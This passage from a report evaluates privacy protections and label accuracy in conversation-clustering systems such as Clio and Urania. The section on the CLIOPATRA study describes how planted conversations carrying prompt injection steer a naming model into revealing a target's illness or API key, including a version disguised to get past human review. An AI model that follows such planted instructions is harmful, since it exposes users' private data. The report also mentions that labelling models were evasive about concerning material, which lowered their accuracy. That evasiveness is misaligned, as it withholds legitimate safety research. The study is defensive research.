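For the test, they ran the auditor on the same sample of 5,000 conversations at three stages. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries. Nearly all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

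The model that names a cluster is given 50 of its summaries. If the 1.5% of summaries that contain private details are spread evenly, the chance that at least one of the 50 contains some is 1 − 0.985^50, or about 53%. The naming model would therefore receive private information for about half the clusters, and the clean result depends on the model leaving that information out.

Finding no private information in a test of this size also doesn't rule out rare failures. Clio's cost estimate assumes 100 conversations per cluster, so 5,000 conversations would make about 50 clusters. If 6% of all cluster descriptions contained private information, a batch of 50 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none. Anthropic's large runs produce thousands of clusters, so the same rate would put private information in many descriptions.

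The auditor also measured the leaks, so any kind of leak it cannot detect would not have appeared in the results. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 1,237 descriptions. Of these, 607 were harmless descriptions from a real Clio run. The other 630 were harmless descriptions that models and human annotators had edited slightly to insert invented private details, such as names, addresses and financial information. The auditor classified 98% of the descriptions correctly, so it made about 25 mistakes. If every mistake was a missed leak, it missed about 4% of the leaks.

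This is good evidence that the auditor detects a name or an address in an otherwise ordinary description. It is weaker evidence that the auditor detects details that identify someone only to a reader who already knows something about them, since people made the private examples by inserting details that looked private. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that failures may be correlated across the layers. If a username looks like an ordinary word, for instance, the models that summarise, name and audit may all let it through for the same reason.

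Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, a help page for customers, says the company's testing validated that Clio's research outputs contain no identifiable private information. The tests showed only that the auditor found none in one sample.

### When descriptions quote users

A system that quotes its users can reveal their private information directly. For *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics and planted traceable strings, such as invented email addresses and phone numbers, in most of them. K-means sorted the conversations into 54 clusters, 52 of which contained planted strings. When the software described each cluster by quoting example conversations, planted strings appeared in the descriptions of 50 of those 52 clusters.

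Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and had software delete anything in the descriptions that matched a common format for personal details. No planted string appeared in the published descriptions. The size minimum excluded 22 of the 54 clusters, or 41%. Those clusters held only about 7% of the planted strings, so they were probably small, but an analyst looking for unusual requests would want the small ones.

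The deletion rules included patterns written to match the planted strings, so their success is unsurprising. Mehta did not test deletion and the minimum cluster size separately. Deletion probably accounts for most of the protection, because a minimum size does not stop software from quoting someone in a large cluster. Mehta acknowledges that such rules also miss people whom the text describes without naming, such as a developer from a certain town who announced a start-up on a certain day.

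Clio paraphrases each conversation and then describes the paraphrases, so the 50 out of 52 result does not estimate how often Clio leaks private information. It does show that a large cluster alone does not protect privacy if the description can repeat a user's words.

### An attack with planted conversations

These tests all assume that the conversations come from ordinary users. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) studied what happens if some come from an attacker. They posted the paper in March and revised it in October for NeurIPS.

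The researchers attacked a copy of Clio that they had built from Anthropic's published description. They targeted 100 artificial medical chats rather than real users, and based the chats on synthetic patient records covering 47 diseases. A typical chat described a relative's age, sex and symptoms and mentioned an earlier illness. The researchers mixed each target with 1,000 conversations from WildChat and tried to learn the earlier illness from the cluster descriptions alone.

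The attacker in this experiment knows the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and knows that a chat about the patient is in the sample. The attacker sends the chatbot many conversations that resemble the target's. If they end up in the target's cluster, the cluster is large enough to pass the aggregation threshold even though it contains only one real user. The planted conversations also carry hidden instructions for the models that process them (prompt injection), meant to make the naming model include the illness in its description, which the attacker then reads.

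The attack can work only if the first summary mentions the illness, which it often does. When the copy of Clio used Claude models, 49% of the summaries of the target chats included the disease and 53% included the patient's gender. The summarising model seems to treat an illness as the subject of the conversation, which it is, and to count only names and addresses as "personal information".

In the most cautious version, the attacker gives an answer only when a description clearly comes from the planted cluster. Results depended heavily on which company's models ran the system:

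| Models running the copy of Clio | Targets for which the attacker had an answer | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

The widely quoted 65% is therefore the result for the smaller Qwen model, which was far less capable than the models companies now use. The 17% figure is more relevant to a system like Anthropic's. That is still a serious leak, because the attacker knows which answers to trust. A language model with no access to the clusters guessed the right disease 22% of the time from the same age, gender and symptom, but it could not tell which of its guesses were right.

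The attack also works on other subjects. The researchers wrote 100 chats in which a user asks for a web application and includes an API key, a secret code that gives access to an online service. They recovered 56 of the keys using Claude models. These keys may have been easier to recover than keys in real chats, because each chat asked the assistant to reproduce the key exactly.

In a separate test, Annamalai and colleagues ran Clio's auditor on 163 cluster descriptions that had revealed an illness. It flagged none of them and gave more than half the top score of 5. A stronger auditing model did no better.

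The auditor arguably applied its scale correctly. Thousands of people fit a description of a 47-year-old man with breathing trouble and a history of lung cancer, so it rates at least a 3. But the attacker already knows that the man is a particular neighbour, and learns about the cancer from the description. Because the scale measures how many people a description fits, it doesn't capture what the description reveals to someone who already has other information. A more accurate auditor using the same scale would not fix this problem.

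Annamalai and colleagues argue that Clio's privacy protections were meant to cover illnesses, although its instructions do not list them, because "and so on" extends the list and Tamkin and colleagues describe the whole system as preserving privacy. Anthropic has since settled the point in their favour. Its 2026 threat model, which sets out the attacks a system should withstand, counts learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person as a harm and gives a serious medical condition as its example.

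### How realistic the attack is

That threat model appears in Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), which accompanied the studies by Stanford, Oxford and METR. Anthropic publicly released the clusters from those studies in August 2026, so anyone can now try to learn something from them.

According to the threat model, the difficulty of an attack using planted conversations is "far out of proportion to the reward". Anthropic announces the sampling period only after a study, so the attacker doesn't know when to act or what question the researchers will ask. The planted conversations also have to be selected in random sampling, form a cluster above the minimum size and get past automated and human review.

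Sampling is the most convincing of these obstacles. If a company samples one conversation in 1,000, the tenant's conversation has a 0.1% chance of being included, and the attacker can't raise that chance. The attacker also has to send about 1,000 times as many conversations to get the same number included as without sampling. In their main experiments, Annamalai and colleagues assume that the target conversation is already in the sample.

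Larger samples also make the attack harder, because other conversations are more likely to take the place of the planted ones in the target's cluster. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the attacker got an answer for 26% of targets in samples of 1,000 conversations, 8% in samples of 10,000 and 2% in samples of 100,000. All the answers at 100,000 were still correct. The studies Anthropic released used even larger samples.

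Human review is less of an obstacle to the attack. Annamalai and colleagues designed a version that disguises the leaked illness in a harmless-looking description. Reviewers who look for names and odd phrasing would have little reason to stop it. With Claude models, this version produced answers for 25% of targets, compared with 26% for the undisguised version.

Some groups can also send enormous numbers of conversations. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert, industrial-scale campaigns, often run through networks of fraudulent accounts, to copy its models' abilities. Those abilities are worth a great deal of money. Few people would spend as much as these campaigns do for a small chance of learning one patient's diagnosis, though a government pursuing a dissident might. An attacker who would accept anyone's secret would have better odds,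 but nobody has yet shown that an untargeted attack works.

Anthropic also commissioned a team at Imperial College London's AI Security and Privacy Lab to try to identify users from the clusters. The team had two weeks, $1,000 in Claude credits, and an earlier version of the threat model. It identified nobody and found no violation of the threat model, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project because the description had kept phrases specific to that tool.

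Anthropic does not consider this a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project and none of them could be identified. That seems right, but the tool's wording had survived a summary, a cluster description and a manual review of every cluster. Distinctive wording from a small firm's private software could in principle survive the same way. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum number of users substantially, change how it generates descriptions and run the Imperial team's method on future releases.

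Annamalai and colleagues correctly object that the audit did not test their attacker, because the Imperial team received finished clusters and had no opportunity to plant anything. The audit is evidence that an outsider with public information and a capable AI model will struggle to identify people in this release. This matters because such outsiders are far more common than the attacker in *CLIOPATRA*, and they have succeeded elsewhere. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) reports re-identifying participants in interview transcripts that Anthropic had published. Unlike a cluster description, which merges many people's accounts, a transcript preserves one person's account in detail.

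The privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines, writing as Ted, argued in *Research highlight* (March 2026) that privacy claims should meet the same standard as security claims, with a stated attacker and a full analysis. But he accepted that Clio might not need a formal guarantee in practice, partly because Anthropic was not sharing the data publicly. The August release removed that reason, though another he gave, sampling, still applies.

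Anthropic is probably right, then, that planted conversations pose only a tiny risk to any one user. But this is mostly because Anthropic samples conversations and keeps the dates of a study secret beforehand. Clio's summaries, threshold and auditor were supposed to make the output safe by themselves, and they do not stop this attack. A company that copied Clio's design but analysed every conversation, or announced its sampling dates in advance, would be much more exposed.

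### Small groups and missing numbers

A cluster can also harm people without identifying any of them. Suppose a cluster's description revealed that tenants on one named estate were planning to withhold their rent. The landlord would not know who had asked the chatbot for advice, but could act against every tenant on the estate. Tamkin and colleagues mention this risk to group privacy and say that their tests suggest it is unlikely.

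Anthropic's threat model counts revealing a sensitive fact about a small, recognisable group, such as a local religious congregation, as a harm. It excludes facts about large populations, since research on AI use consists of such facts. How small a group must be to count depends on the subject. Anthropic considers it less serious to narrow a cluster to 20 real people when the subject is swimming than when it is ending a relationship.

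Clio's auditor instead applies the same threshold however sensitive the subject is. A description that narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people scores 3 and passes, whether it concerns swimmers or undocumented migrants in one town. The ban on proper nouns should keep the town's name out, but if the name appeared anyway, the scale would not require the software to remove the cluster.

Thresholds also don't always hide how small a category is. If researchers sort a cluster of 100 conversations by how frustrated the user was, and publish that 70% showed low frustration and 29% medium, readers can work out that the "high" category contains one conversation, even if the software hides it for being too small. Anthropic acknowledges this and treats it as a harm only if it leads to one of the disclosures above.

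### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change what is published. It applies to the procedure that produces the output, and it holds whatever the attacker already knows. Call the procedure *M*, and let *x* and *x*′ be two collections of conversations that are identical except that one of them contains one extra conversation. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *E* of possible outputs,

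$$\Pr[M(x)\in E]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in E]+\delta .$$

With a small ε, any output is almost as likely without the tenant's conversation as with it, so nobody can infer much about her from the output. Procedures achieve this by adding random noise.

Suppose the aggregation threshold is 25 conversations and an attacker has planted 24 that resemble the tenant's. With an exact threshold, the cluster appears if her conversation is in it and stays hidden otherwise, so the attacker learns for certain whether her conversation is there.

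Now let the software add noise to the count before comparing it with 25. A common choice is the discrete Laplace distribution, under which the noise equals the whole number *z* with probability

$$\Pr[\text{noise}=z]=\frac{1-e^{-\varepsilon}}{1+e^{-\varepsilon}}\;e^{-\varepsilon|z|}.$$

If ε is about 0.69, so that *e*^ε = 2, the noise is 0 with probability 1/3, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, +2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, and so on. With the tenant's conversation, the true count is 25, and the cluster appears if the noise is 0 or more, which has a probability of 2/3. Without it, the true count is 24, and the cluster appears only if the noise is at least 1, which has a probability of 1/3. The ratio of these two probabilities is 2, the most the definition allows. An attacker who started with even odds and sees the cluster can be only 67% sure that her conversation is there.

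In this example δ is zero. A nonzero δ is needed when an output would be impossible without one person's data, such as a published keyword that only the tenant used. The probability of that output without her data is zero, and any multiple of zero is still zero, so the formula can't be satisfied without δ. δ caps the probability of such outputs, so designers choose a tiny value, such as one in 100,000.

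The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 5, an output can be 148 times as likely with the tenant's conversation as without it. At ε = 25, the factor is about 72 billion, so the formal guarantee provides practically no protection.

### Urania

Google researchers built *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a system like Clio with a differential privacy guarantee. It starts as Clio does, by summarising each conversation and turning the summary into an embedding. A differentially private version of k-means then outputs only noisy cluster centres, and the software assigns each conversation to the nearest one. It adds noise to each cluster's size and skips any cluster whose noisy size is below a threshold.

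For the remaining clusters, a language model reads a sample of conversations and picks up to five keywords for each from a fixed list of about 200. The software counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent. A language model then writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone.

The model that writes the description never reads a conversation or a summary. For the tenant's cluster, it might receive the keywords "landlord", "deposit" and "letter", but it never receives her address, so it can't reveal it. Instructions planted in a conversation can affect the model only by changing which keywords are frequent. Unlike Clio's protections, the guarantee therefore doesn't depend on a model following its instructions. The ε values of the steps add up, so the designers have to divide a total ε among clustering, cluster sizes and keywords.

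Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M against a simplified copy of Clio with no formal protection. They measured what share of the topics in the copy's descriptions also appeared in Urania's:

| Setting | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Share of topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | unlimited | unlimited | 0.907 |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 0.723 |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 0.461 |
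| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 0.271 |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 0.078 |

Writing descriptions from keywords lowers coverage only slightly, since coverage without noise is still 0.907. Most of the loss comes from the noise. The number of clusters falls from about 3,700 at the loosest setting to 300 at the strictest, because noisy clustering finds fewer usable centres and puts many of them far from any conversations. The loss is probably greater for some topics than others, since between the two loosest settings the number of clusters falls by 11% but coverage falls by 36%. Noise can also let an empty cluster pass the size test by chance. The software then gives it random keywords, and the model describes conversations that never happened.

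A language model asked to compare descriptions preferred Urania's between 62% and 70% of the time. This is weak evidence in Urania's favour, because both systems averaged below 1.4 when the model scored their descriptions separately on a scale of 1 to 5.

The guarantee covers single conversations, but most people have many. In the example with *e*^ε = 2, the limit for someone with ten conversations is 2^10, or 1,024, which is too high to give much protection. Liu and colleagues leave protection across all of a user's conversations to future work.

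Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania. (Peter Kairouz of Google co-wrote both papers.) They used very loose privacy settings and a keyword list made up of the possible diseases, which favours the attacker. At ε = 25, the attacker answered correctly between 15% and 51% of the time, depending on the models, compared with 100% against Clio. At ε = 50, the range was 58% to 100%. The noise evidently helps even where the formula guarantees almost no privacy, because a description may now name a disease that nobody in the cluster has, so the attacker can no longer tell a real leak from a random one.

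Urania loses too much at its stricter settings for a team that wants a thousand detailed clusters. A fixed list of categories avoids most of these losses. OpenAI uses such lists and publishes only figures that combine at least 100 users. Annamalai and colleagues think an attacker could still pad those figures with planted accounts, but they accept that fixed labels can leak much less than free text.

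Adding noise to such figures would make them only slightly less accurate. Suppose a company sorts 100,000 conversations into 24 topics, one topic each, and adds the noise from the example above to every count. Each count has about a one in 1,500 chance of being off by more than 10, and an error of 10 is negligible for a topic with 28,000 conversations. Such an error would matter only for categories with a few dozen conversations or fewer. A company could therefore publish noisy counts for a fixed taxonomy with a formal privacy guarantee for each conversation, and keep the detailed cluster descriptions for its own staff.

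## Testing whether the labels are right

A label can be wrong for three reasons. The summary may be inaccurate, for example by describing a request for a rental contract when the tenant wanted a letter about her deposit. The summary may be accurate, but the software may put the conversation in the wrong category, such as insurance claims. Or the category may fit the tenant's letter but, like "help with everyday matters", be too broad to help anyone choose test questions.

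Inaccurate summaries, misplaced conversations and poorly chosen categories need separate tests. To check a summary, someone has to read the conversation. Checking placement means comparing the category's definition with its members. Whether the category itself is sensible depends on how consistently people can apply it and whether it makes distinctions that matter for the decision at hand.

### The 2024 checks on Clio

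Tamkin and colleagues checked each step of their system by hand, then tested the whole system on artificial conversations. They used Claude 3 models, which are long out of date, so the results don't measure how Anthropic's system performs now. But Anthropic still quoted one of the results in August 2026, and the test designs show which conclusions such figures can and cannot support.

Raters read 200 conversations to check the summaries. Half were a random sample from Claude.ai, and the other half had ended with a message that Anthropic's safety tools flagged. The raters judged 96% of the summaries accurate (93% in the random half and 98% in the flagged half). Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. If the tenant had also asked how to get into her landlord's email account, the summary might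 have mentioned only that. With seven errors in only 100 conversations, the true error rate for the random half could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%.

On the same 200 conversations, the labelling model's concern scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human scores, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation is probably lower in ordinary traffic, because half of the sample was flagged conversations, which include many extreme cases that are easy to rank.

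To check placement, reviewers went through 5,904 assignments in 100 clusters of ordinary conversations and 83 clusters of flagged ones. About 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there, such as a request to analyse a stock in a cluster about business case studies. The titles were accurate for 99% of the ordinary clusters and 96% of the flagged ones, where the faulty titles were usually too generic about the type of harm.

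This test measures whether the members of a cluster belong in it, but not how many similar conversations ended up in a neighbouring cluster. The 3% figure therefore doesn't mean that a cluster's size is accurate to within 3%.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the whole system on artificial conversations whose correct categories they knew in advance. They wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, by hand. A Claude model then invented narrower topics within each category, wrote opening prompts in 15 languages and continued them into 19,476 conversations. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without access to the categories, and then assigned each cluster to one of the 20. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

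On a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 concerning topics, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the labelling model's evasiveness about such material and partly to the test data, because the model that wrote the conversations was also evasive and some categories overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices. This is plausible, but it is unclear how much of the drop would remain with better test data. That matters because safety teams rely on these categories.

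The 94% figure probably overstates how well the system sorts real conversations. Each artificial conversation started from one category, but Anthropic estimates that about 10% of real Claude.ai conversations span several topics, and the system gives each of them only one cluster. A Claude model also wrote the artificial conversations, and it may have expressed each topic in terms that the other Claude models sorting them would easily recognise.

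These figures don't measure whether the categories are sensible. Reviewers found 97% of the higher-level titles accurate, but a title like "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields" is accurate for nearly anything. When Clio created its own top-level categories for the artificial data, it put many questions about geopolitics into "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". An analyst couldn't use that category to find out how often people ask about geopolitics. Tamkin and colleagues call such clusters valid but suboptimal.

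### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

The usual way to test a labelling model is to have people label some of the same conversations and count how often their labels match the model's. This count is misleading when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose a person reads 1,000 conversations and labels 50 of them as requests for legal help. A program that never uses the legal label would match the person on the other 950, so agreement would be 95% even though the program missed every legal request.

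Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of conversations on which the two labellers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each used every label as often as before but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the program that never assigns the label "legal", *p*ₒ and *p*ₑ are both 0.95, so kappa is 0. Now take a fairly good model that labels 50 conversations as legal, 40 of them correctly. It agrees with the person on 980 of the 1,000 conversations, only three percentage points more than the useless program, but *p*ₑ is 0.905, so kappa is 0.79.

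Roy Chowdhury and Garimella checked two of their classifiers this way. One author labelled 194 conversations without seeing the model's answers. For the purpose of a conversation (work, coursework or personal), the model agreed with the human labels 88% of the time, and kappa was 0.82. For the manner of use (asking, doing or expressing), agreement was slightly lower, at 81%, but kappa was much lower, at 0.55.

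The problem label was "expressing", which covers conversations in which users express themselves and are not mainly asking for information or delegating a task. The model found 78% of the conversations that the human had labelled "expressing", but the human agreed with only 35% of the model's "expressing" labels. The model therefore used the label about 2.2 times as often as the human did (0.78 divided by 0.35). Roy Chowdhury and Garimella report that expressive conversations grew to roughly a fifth of the total in every country, and they rightly treat this figure as a noisy upper bound. If the same error applied throughout, the true share would be nearer a tenth.

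For the 24 topics, they compared their totals with OpenAI's published shares. This is a weaker check, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. If the model files 500 health questions under cooking and 500 cooking questions under health, both totals are still correct.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) reports much lower kappas, which are easy to quote for the wrong label. The study used GPT-4o mini to label each conversation by the user's intent, the subject and whether the chatbot completed the task. The kappas are 0.57 for intent and 0.70 for subject. They come from the earlier work on TnT-LLM, which tested GPT-4 with similar prompts, so they are only indirect evidence about GPT-4o mini's labels.

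The low figures concern only task completion. Hicke and Tomlinson took 300 WildChat conversations, 100 for each of the model's labels ("completed", "partially completed" and "not completed"), and labelled them separately without seeing the model's labels. They agreed with each other on 62% (kappa 0.25). The model agreed with one of them on 52% (kappa 0.29) and with the other on 39% (kappa 0.12).

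The sample had equal numbers of each label, so rare labels counted for far more than they do in real use. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore weighted the results by how often the model used each label, and estimated that the two annotators would agree with it on 72% and 81% of all WildChat conversations. Much of that agreement could occur by chance, because the weighted figures imply that the model labelled about 82% of WildChat conversations "completed". Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and applying the same weights to the published counts gives kappas of roughly 0.3 and 0.2, hardly better than without weighting. Labelling every conversation "completed" would match one annotator about as often as the model did, and the other more often, at about 92%.

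The main problem was the category's definition, not the model. The annotators disagreed mostly about conversations with no task in them, such as one where the user typed only "Hi". One annotator called these completed and the other did not. The definition didn't cover these conversations, so no model could have labelled them correctly. If Hicke and Tomlinson had tested only the model, they might have blamed it for this fault. They now interpret the label as a rough sign of how concrete the user's task was.

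### Faults in the question

Labels can also mislead because the question was bad, even if the labelling model answered it faithfully. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's 2026 pilot with outside researchers. The pilot's design made such faults hard to catch.

Each of the three groups wrote its own questions, and Anthropic's staff helped put them into a form the system could run. The groups tried the questions on WildChat and had a final chance to revise them. After legal and privacy reviews, Anthropic ran the questions on Claude data from individual accounts in April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai, and METR studied the coding tool Claude Code. Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before releasing the results, which the groups then had about 60 days to analyse.

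Anthropic's staff rewrite a question many times over several weeks. Anthropic explains that outside groups could not do this because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. These groups had to rely on WildChat, whose casual and creative conversations did not reveal every bad question. For instance, a question about how a user reacts to criticism might work well on short stories but fail on a long debugging session.

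Anthropic withdrew the results for one question from Oxford's study because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading cluster descriptions. Oxford was studying how people feel when they use Claude, which is harder to infer from a transcript than the topic of conversation. The published share of clusters that Anthropic removed or edited for Oxford, 3.33%, excludes this question. Staff were reviewing descriptions, so they could have missed a misleading one that looked plausible.

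Anthropic's guidance for the groups describes two recurring faults, one of which is the forced answer. If a question requires a judgement about every conversation, the model makes one whether or not the conversation supports it. In Anthropic's invented example, the question is about the user's attitude to running. If a user wants book recommendations, the model might answer that they dislike running, since reading suggests a preference for sitting still. Similarly, a model asked to criticise Claude's conduct in each conversation will always find something, however small. Every conversation then ends up in a cluster that describes a problem, and an analyst could conclude that problems are everywhere.

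Adding one line to the question that gives an explicit "nothing notable" option can largely prevent this fault. Alternatively, a separate classifier can select the relevant conversations beforehand.

Descriptions also tend to assume the worst. Clio's prompts encourage specific names for harmful behaviour, and Claude's tendency to name problems adds to the effect. Legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice", agreement "uncritical sycophancy", and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". The tenant's letter could thus end up in a cluster whose name sounds like a safety failure. A cluster's name also tends to reflect its most worrying conversations more than its typical ones.

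Anthropic adds that the 2024 accuracy figures, including the 94% and the 3%, apply only to questions about the topic of a conversation. Those tests did not validate questions about Claude's behaviour or the user's emotions. Stanford found that more than half of the conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Deciding whether a task is consequential takes judgement beyond identifying its topic, so the 2024 figures don't measure how accurate that finding is.

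METR ran a better test by using outside data. It asked Claude to estimate how long each coding task would have taken without AI, and found that such estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. But the correlation would be the same if Claude doubled every estimate, so it can't rule out a constant exaggeration. That error would distort METR's estimate of the total time saved, though not its comparison between newer and older models.

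### Rare categories

A labelling model can be right about 99% of conversations and still be wrong about most of what it flags. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 conversations contain fraudulent letters to landlords (a prevalence of 0.1%). If the model flags 90% of those conversations (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 99% of the others unflagged (its specificity), it will flag 900 conversations correctly and 9,990 incorrectly, so about 92% of its flags will be wrong.

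| | Fraudulent | Not fraudulent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged conversations, about 8%, are fraudulent. An analyst who reports the flagged share as the fraud rate would publish 1.09%, nearly eleven times the true rate.

If the error rates are known, the analyst can work backwards. Let *θ* be the true share, *p* the flagged share, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. The flagged share consists of correct flags and false alarms, so

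$$p=Se\cdot\theta+(1-Sp)(1-\theta),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \theta=\frac{p+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models. In the example, it gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89, or 0.1%, which is the true rate.

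The correction is exact here only because the assumed error rates are exact. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the specificity can double the estimate or make it negative. If the analyst assumed 99% and the true specificity were 99.1%, the model would flag 9,891 conversations and the formula would give a negative share. If the true specificity were 98.9%, the formula would give 0.21%, twice the true share.

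A small test can't measure specificity that precisely. With 1,000 hand-checked harmless conversations, the margin of error on a false-alarm rate of 1% is about 0.6 points, six times the prevalence in question. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study, shows the same limit in practice. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments on scientific papers made similar points, and measured the model's specificity on 94 dissimilar pairs, of which the model judged 91 correctly. With that specificity, the correction sets the estimated prevalence to zero whenever the flagged share is below 3.2%. This does little harm when similar pairs are common, but it would reduce the estimates for most kinds of misuse to zero.

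The formula also becomes unreliable when the labeller is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that as the labeller approaches guessing, the denominator, *Se* + *Sp* − 1, approaches zero, which greatly magnifies small errors in the numerator. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a worse case, a model that checked an automated transaction service and caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault. In one batch it flagged nothing, so there was no signal to correct. If a dashboard shows zero fraudulent letters, there may be none, or the model may be unable to recognise them.

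Pinterest has used language models every day for over a year to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains that for rare violations, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the rate of misses. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to reduce false alarms. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest change it wants to detect. In the letters example, the false-alarm rate is more than nine tenths of the measured prevalence.

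An easier way to find out how many flags are right is to read some of them. If staff check a random 500 of the 10,890 flagged conversations, they will find about 41 fraudulent letters. This implies about 900 correct flags in total, give or take 260, and requires no estimate of specificity. Because the estimate leaves out the 100 letters that the model missed, it gives only a lower limit on the true share of fraudulent letters.

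The missed letters are much harder to find because they make up about one in 9,900 of the unflagged conversations. Staff who read 3,000 of these at random would most likely find none, and still could not rule out several hundred missed letters in the full set. Pinterest addresses this problem by giving content with a high score from a separate risk model a better chance of selection. It then weights each item by the inverse of that chance, so an item with a one in ten chance counts as ten. The estimate remains unbiased, and the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by number of views alone. An AI company could do the same with concern scores.

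All of this assumes that the error rates measured on the test set also hold in the data. A test set of obvious fraud and small talk will make both rates look lower than they are. Dobi and colleagues therefore draw their validation sample from the same daily sample they measure.

### Combining human and model labels

For common categories there is a method that doesn't need the sensitivity or the specificity at all. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the model's labels for a large sample and use a small set of human labels to estimate how far off they are on average. The version for a simple share, as *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) sets it out, is

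$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(\tilde X_i)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_i-f(X_i)\bigr).$$

The first term is the share of the *N* unchecked conversations that the model labels positive. In the second term, *Y*ᵢ is the human label and *f*(*X*ᵢ) is the model's label for each of the *n* checked conversations, both recorded as 1 or 0. This term is therefore the model's average error with its sign reversed.

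Suppose a model labels 12% of 100,000 conversations as requests for legal help. People then read another 1,000 conversations, chosen at random. They label 90 of these as legal and the model labels 115, with 85 labeled legal by both. The model overstates the share by 25 in 1,000, or 2.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 9.5%.

The human labels alone would give an estimate of 9.0%, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. The combined estimate has a margin of about 1.2 points, because it uses the human labels only to estimate the model's average error, and the model and human labels differ on just 35 conversations. To get the same precision from human labels alone, people would have to read about 2,300 conversations.

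The method makes no assumption about the model, so a bad model increases the margin of error but does not bias the estimate. In the original version, the margin could be larger than with the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the model's labels by a factor *λ* wherever they appear in the formula. Setting *λ* to 0 uses only the human labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed *λ*, even if the model is biased, so software can choose the value that gives the smallest margin.

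The method requires the checked conversations to be drawn at random from the same population as the rest, so a company can't label 1,000 WildChat conversations and use them to correct an estimate for Claude. The method also doesn't help much with rare categories. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain one fraudulent letter on average and would have a 37% chance of containing none.

The choice between the two methods therefore depends on what the analyst can check. Prediction-powered inference is safer for common categories because it can fail in fewer ways, but it needs new human labels for each population. The Rogan–Gladen correction needs less labeling because it can reuse previously measured error rates, but it is correct only as long as those rates stay the same.

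### How the choice of model changes the conclusion

Most people who use these labels want to compare groups rather than estimate a single percentage. For example, they might ask whether people in one country request more legal help than people in another, or whether new users get more refusals. Labelling errors can create or hide such differences even when most labels are right.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets, such as judging whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing, and had 18 language models label the texts with several prompts each, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels.

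The best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest about 50%. A wrong conclusion means finding a statistically significant difference that the human labels do not show, missing one that they do show, or getting its direction wrong. Random conclusions would have been wrong about 62% of the time.

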